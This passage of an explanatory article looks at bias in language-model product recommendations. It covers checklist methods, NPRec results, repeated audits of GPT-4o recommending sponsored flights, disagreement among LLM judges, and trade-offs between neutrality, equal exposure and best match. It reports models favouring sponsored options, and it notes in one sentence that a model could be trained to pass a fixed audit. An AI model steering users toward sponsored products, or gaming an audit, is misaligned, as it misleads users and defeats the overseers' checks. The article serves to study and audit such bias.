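Software can also break the decision into steps. The model first turns the request into a checklist, then checks each option against it separately, and compares only those that pass. In the backpack example, a bag that doesn't fit under the seat would be ruled out, however famous its brand.

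This works best for requirements with a clear answer. A brand name could still influence whether the model rates a backpack as "durable". A strict checklist also rejects near misses, such as an excellent backpack that is slightly over budget, and it leaves out needs the user didn't mention.

Results from NPRec suggest that the wrong checklist of guidelines can be worse than none. When the researchers replaced the guidelines for film recommendations, the model's top choice changed 97% of the time. With random guidelines, recall on books was 0.143, less than half the 0.294 that GPT-3.5 achieved with no guidelines. A shop that uses this approach should show customers the checklist and let them correct it before the model compares items.

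### Repeating the same audit

A developer can remove a bias in one version of a model and accidentally bring it back in the next. Running an identical test on every version can catch this. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, whereas Wu and colleagues' earlier results implied about 71%. Maier's team suspects that OpenAI had updated the model under the same name, but the two teams also ran their trials differently.

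The scoring method can matter as much as the model being tested. Maier and colleagues had three LLMs judge the same 1,000 replies from open models, and the judges put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. In an early version of their software, one judge used up its word limit on hidden reasoning before giving a verdict, which made the rate appear to be 4.7%. An auditor should therefore save every reply and rescore them all after changing the judge.

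A fixed test also becomes outdated as new products appear, and a developer could train a model to pass it. Keeping some questions secret and replacing a few each year would help, but replacing more questions makes it harder to compare results over time. Small audits miss small changes, because with 100 trials, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. An audit reduces bias only if someone acts on the result, for example by delaying a release.

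### Neutrality, equal exposure or the best match

Before reducing a bias, developers have to decide what the recommendations should look like instead. One aim is neutrality, meaning no preference between options that do the job equally well. Another is equal exposure, which gives every supplier the same share of recommendations. A third is the best match for each user, based on all the relevant information the model has about them.

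These aims can lead to different recommendations. Suppose a woman with a leaking tap asks a chatbot for a plumber and mentions that she is more comfortable speaking Polish. Khan and Doyle each fix 92% of taps on the first visit, and a newcomer, Novak, fixes 85%. Doyle speaks Polish. So far this month, the chatbot has sent 40 customers to Khan, 40 to Doyle and 10 to Novak.

| Aim | Recommendation | Reason |
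|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Khan or Doyle, chosen at random | They are equally good at fixing taps |
| Equal exposure | Novak | Novak has had the fewest customers |
| Best match | Doyle | She can explain the problem in Polish |

Equal exposure leaves some users worse off. If 300 people with leaking taps are divided equally between the three plumbers, about seven more of them will need a second visit than if they all go to Khan or Doyle. But always recommending the best match can be unfair to newcomers. If Novak's 85% comes from only 20 jobs, it could be bad luck, since a plumber as good as Khan would do that badly about one time in five. Novak needs more customers to show that it was bad luck, and future users would benefit from knowing.

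Tests of NPRec show a similar conflict in film recommendations. The table compares it with four other methods of reducing popularity bias. IPS and DICE are conventional recommenders, and the other three, including NPRec, use a small Qwen model. Each method had to pick, from 20 candidates, one of the two films the user had chosen, so random guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

| Method | Found a film the user chose | Share of little-known films recommended at least once |
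|---|---|---|
| IPS | 9.8% | 27.8% |
| DICE | 34.0% | 18.3% |
| D²LR | 19.1% | 21.4% |
| SPRec | 18.9% | 27.9% |
| NPRec | 20.2% | 27.2% |

DICE was the most accurate but recommended the smallest share of little-known films. IPS recommended many more of them but did no better than chance at finding what users wanted. A developer who measured only how often little-known films were recommended would rate IPS highly, although it would be almost useless to someone choosing a film.

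The accuracy figures may also overstate the benefit of recommending popular films. The 18 wrong answers for each user were chosen at random, while the right answers were films the user had watched and rated, which tend to be better known. A method could therefore score well partly by picking the more famous candidates.

Best match is the easiest standard to justify when someone asks for a recommendation, because the person wants help with their own need. Equal exposure is easiest to justify between options that the evidence can't separate, where the choice makes little difference to the user but may matter a great deal to the supplier. Developers would still have to decide how close two options must be to count as tied. Users get worse recommendations if the margin is too wide, and the same few suppliers keep getting recommended if it is too narrow.
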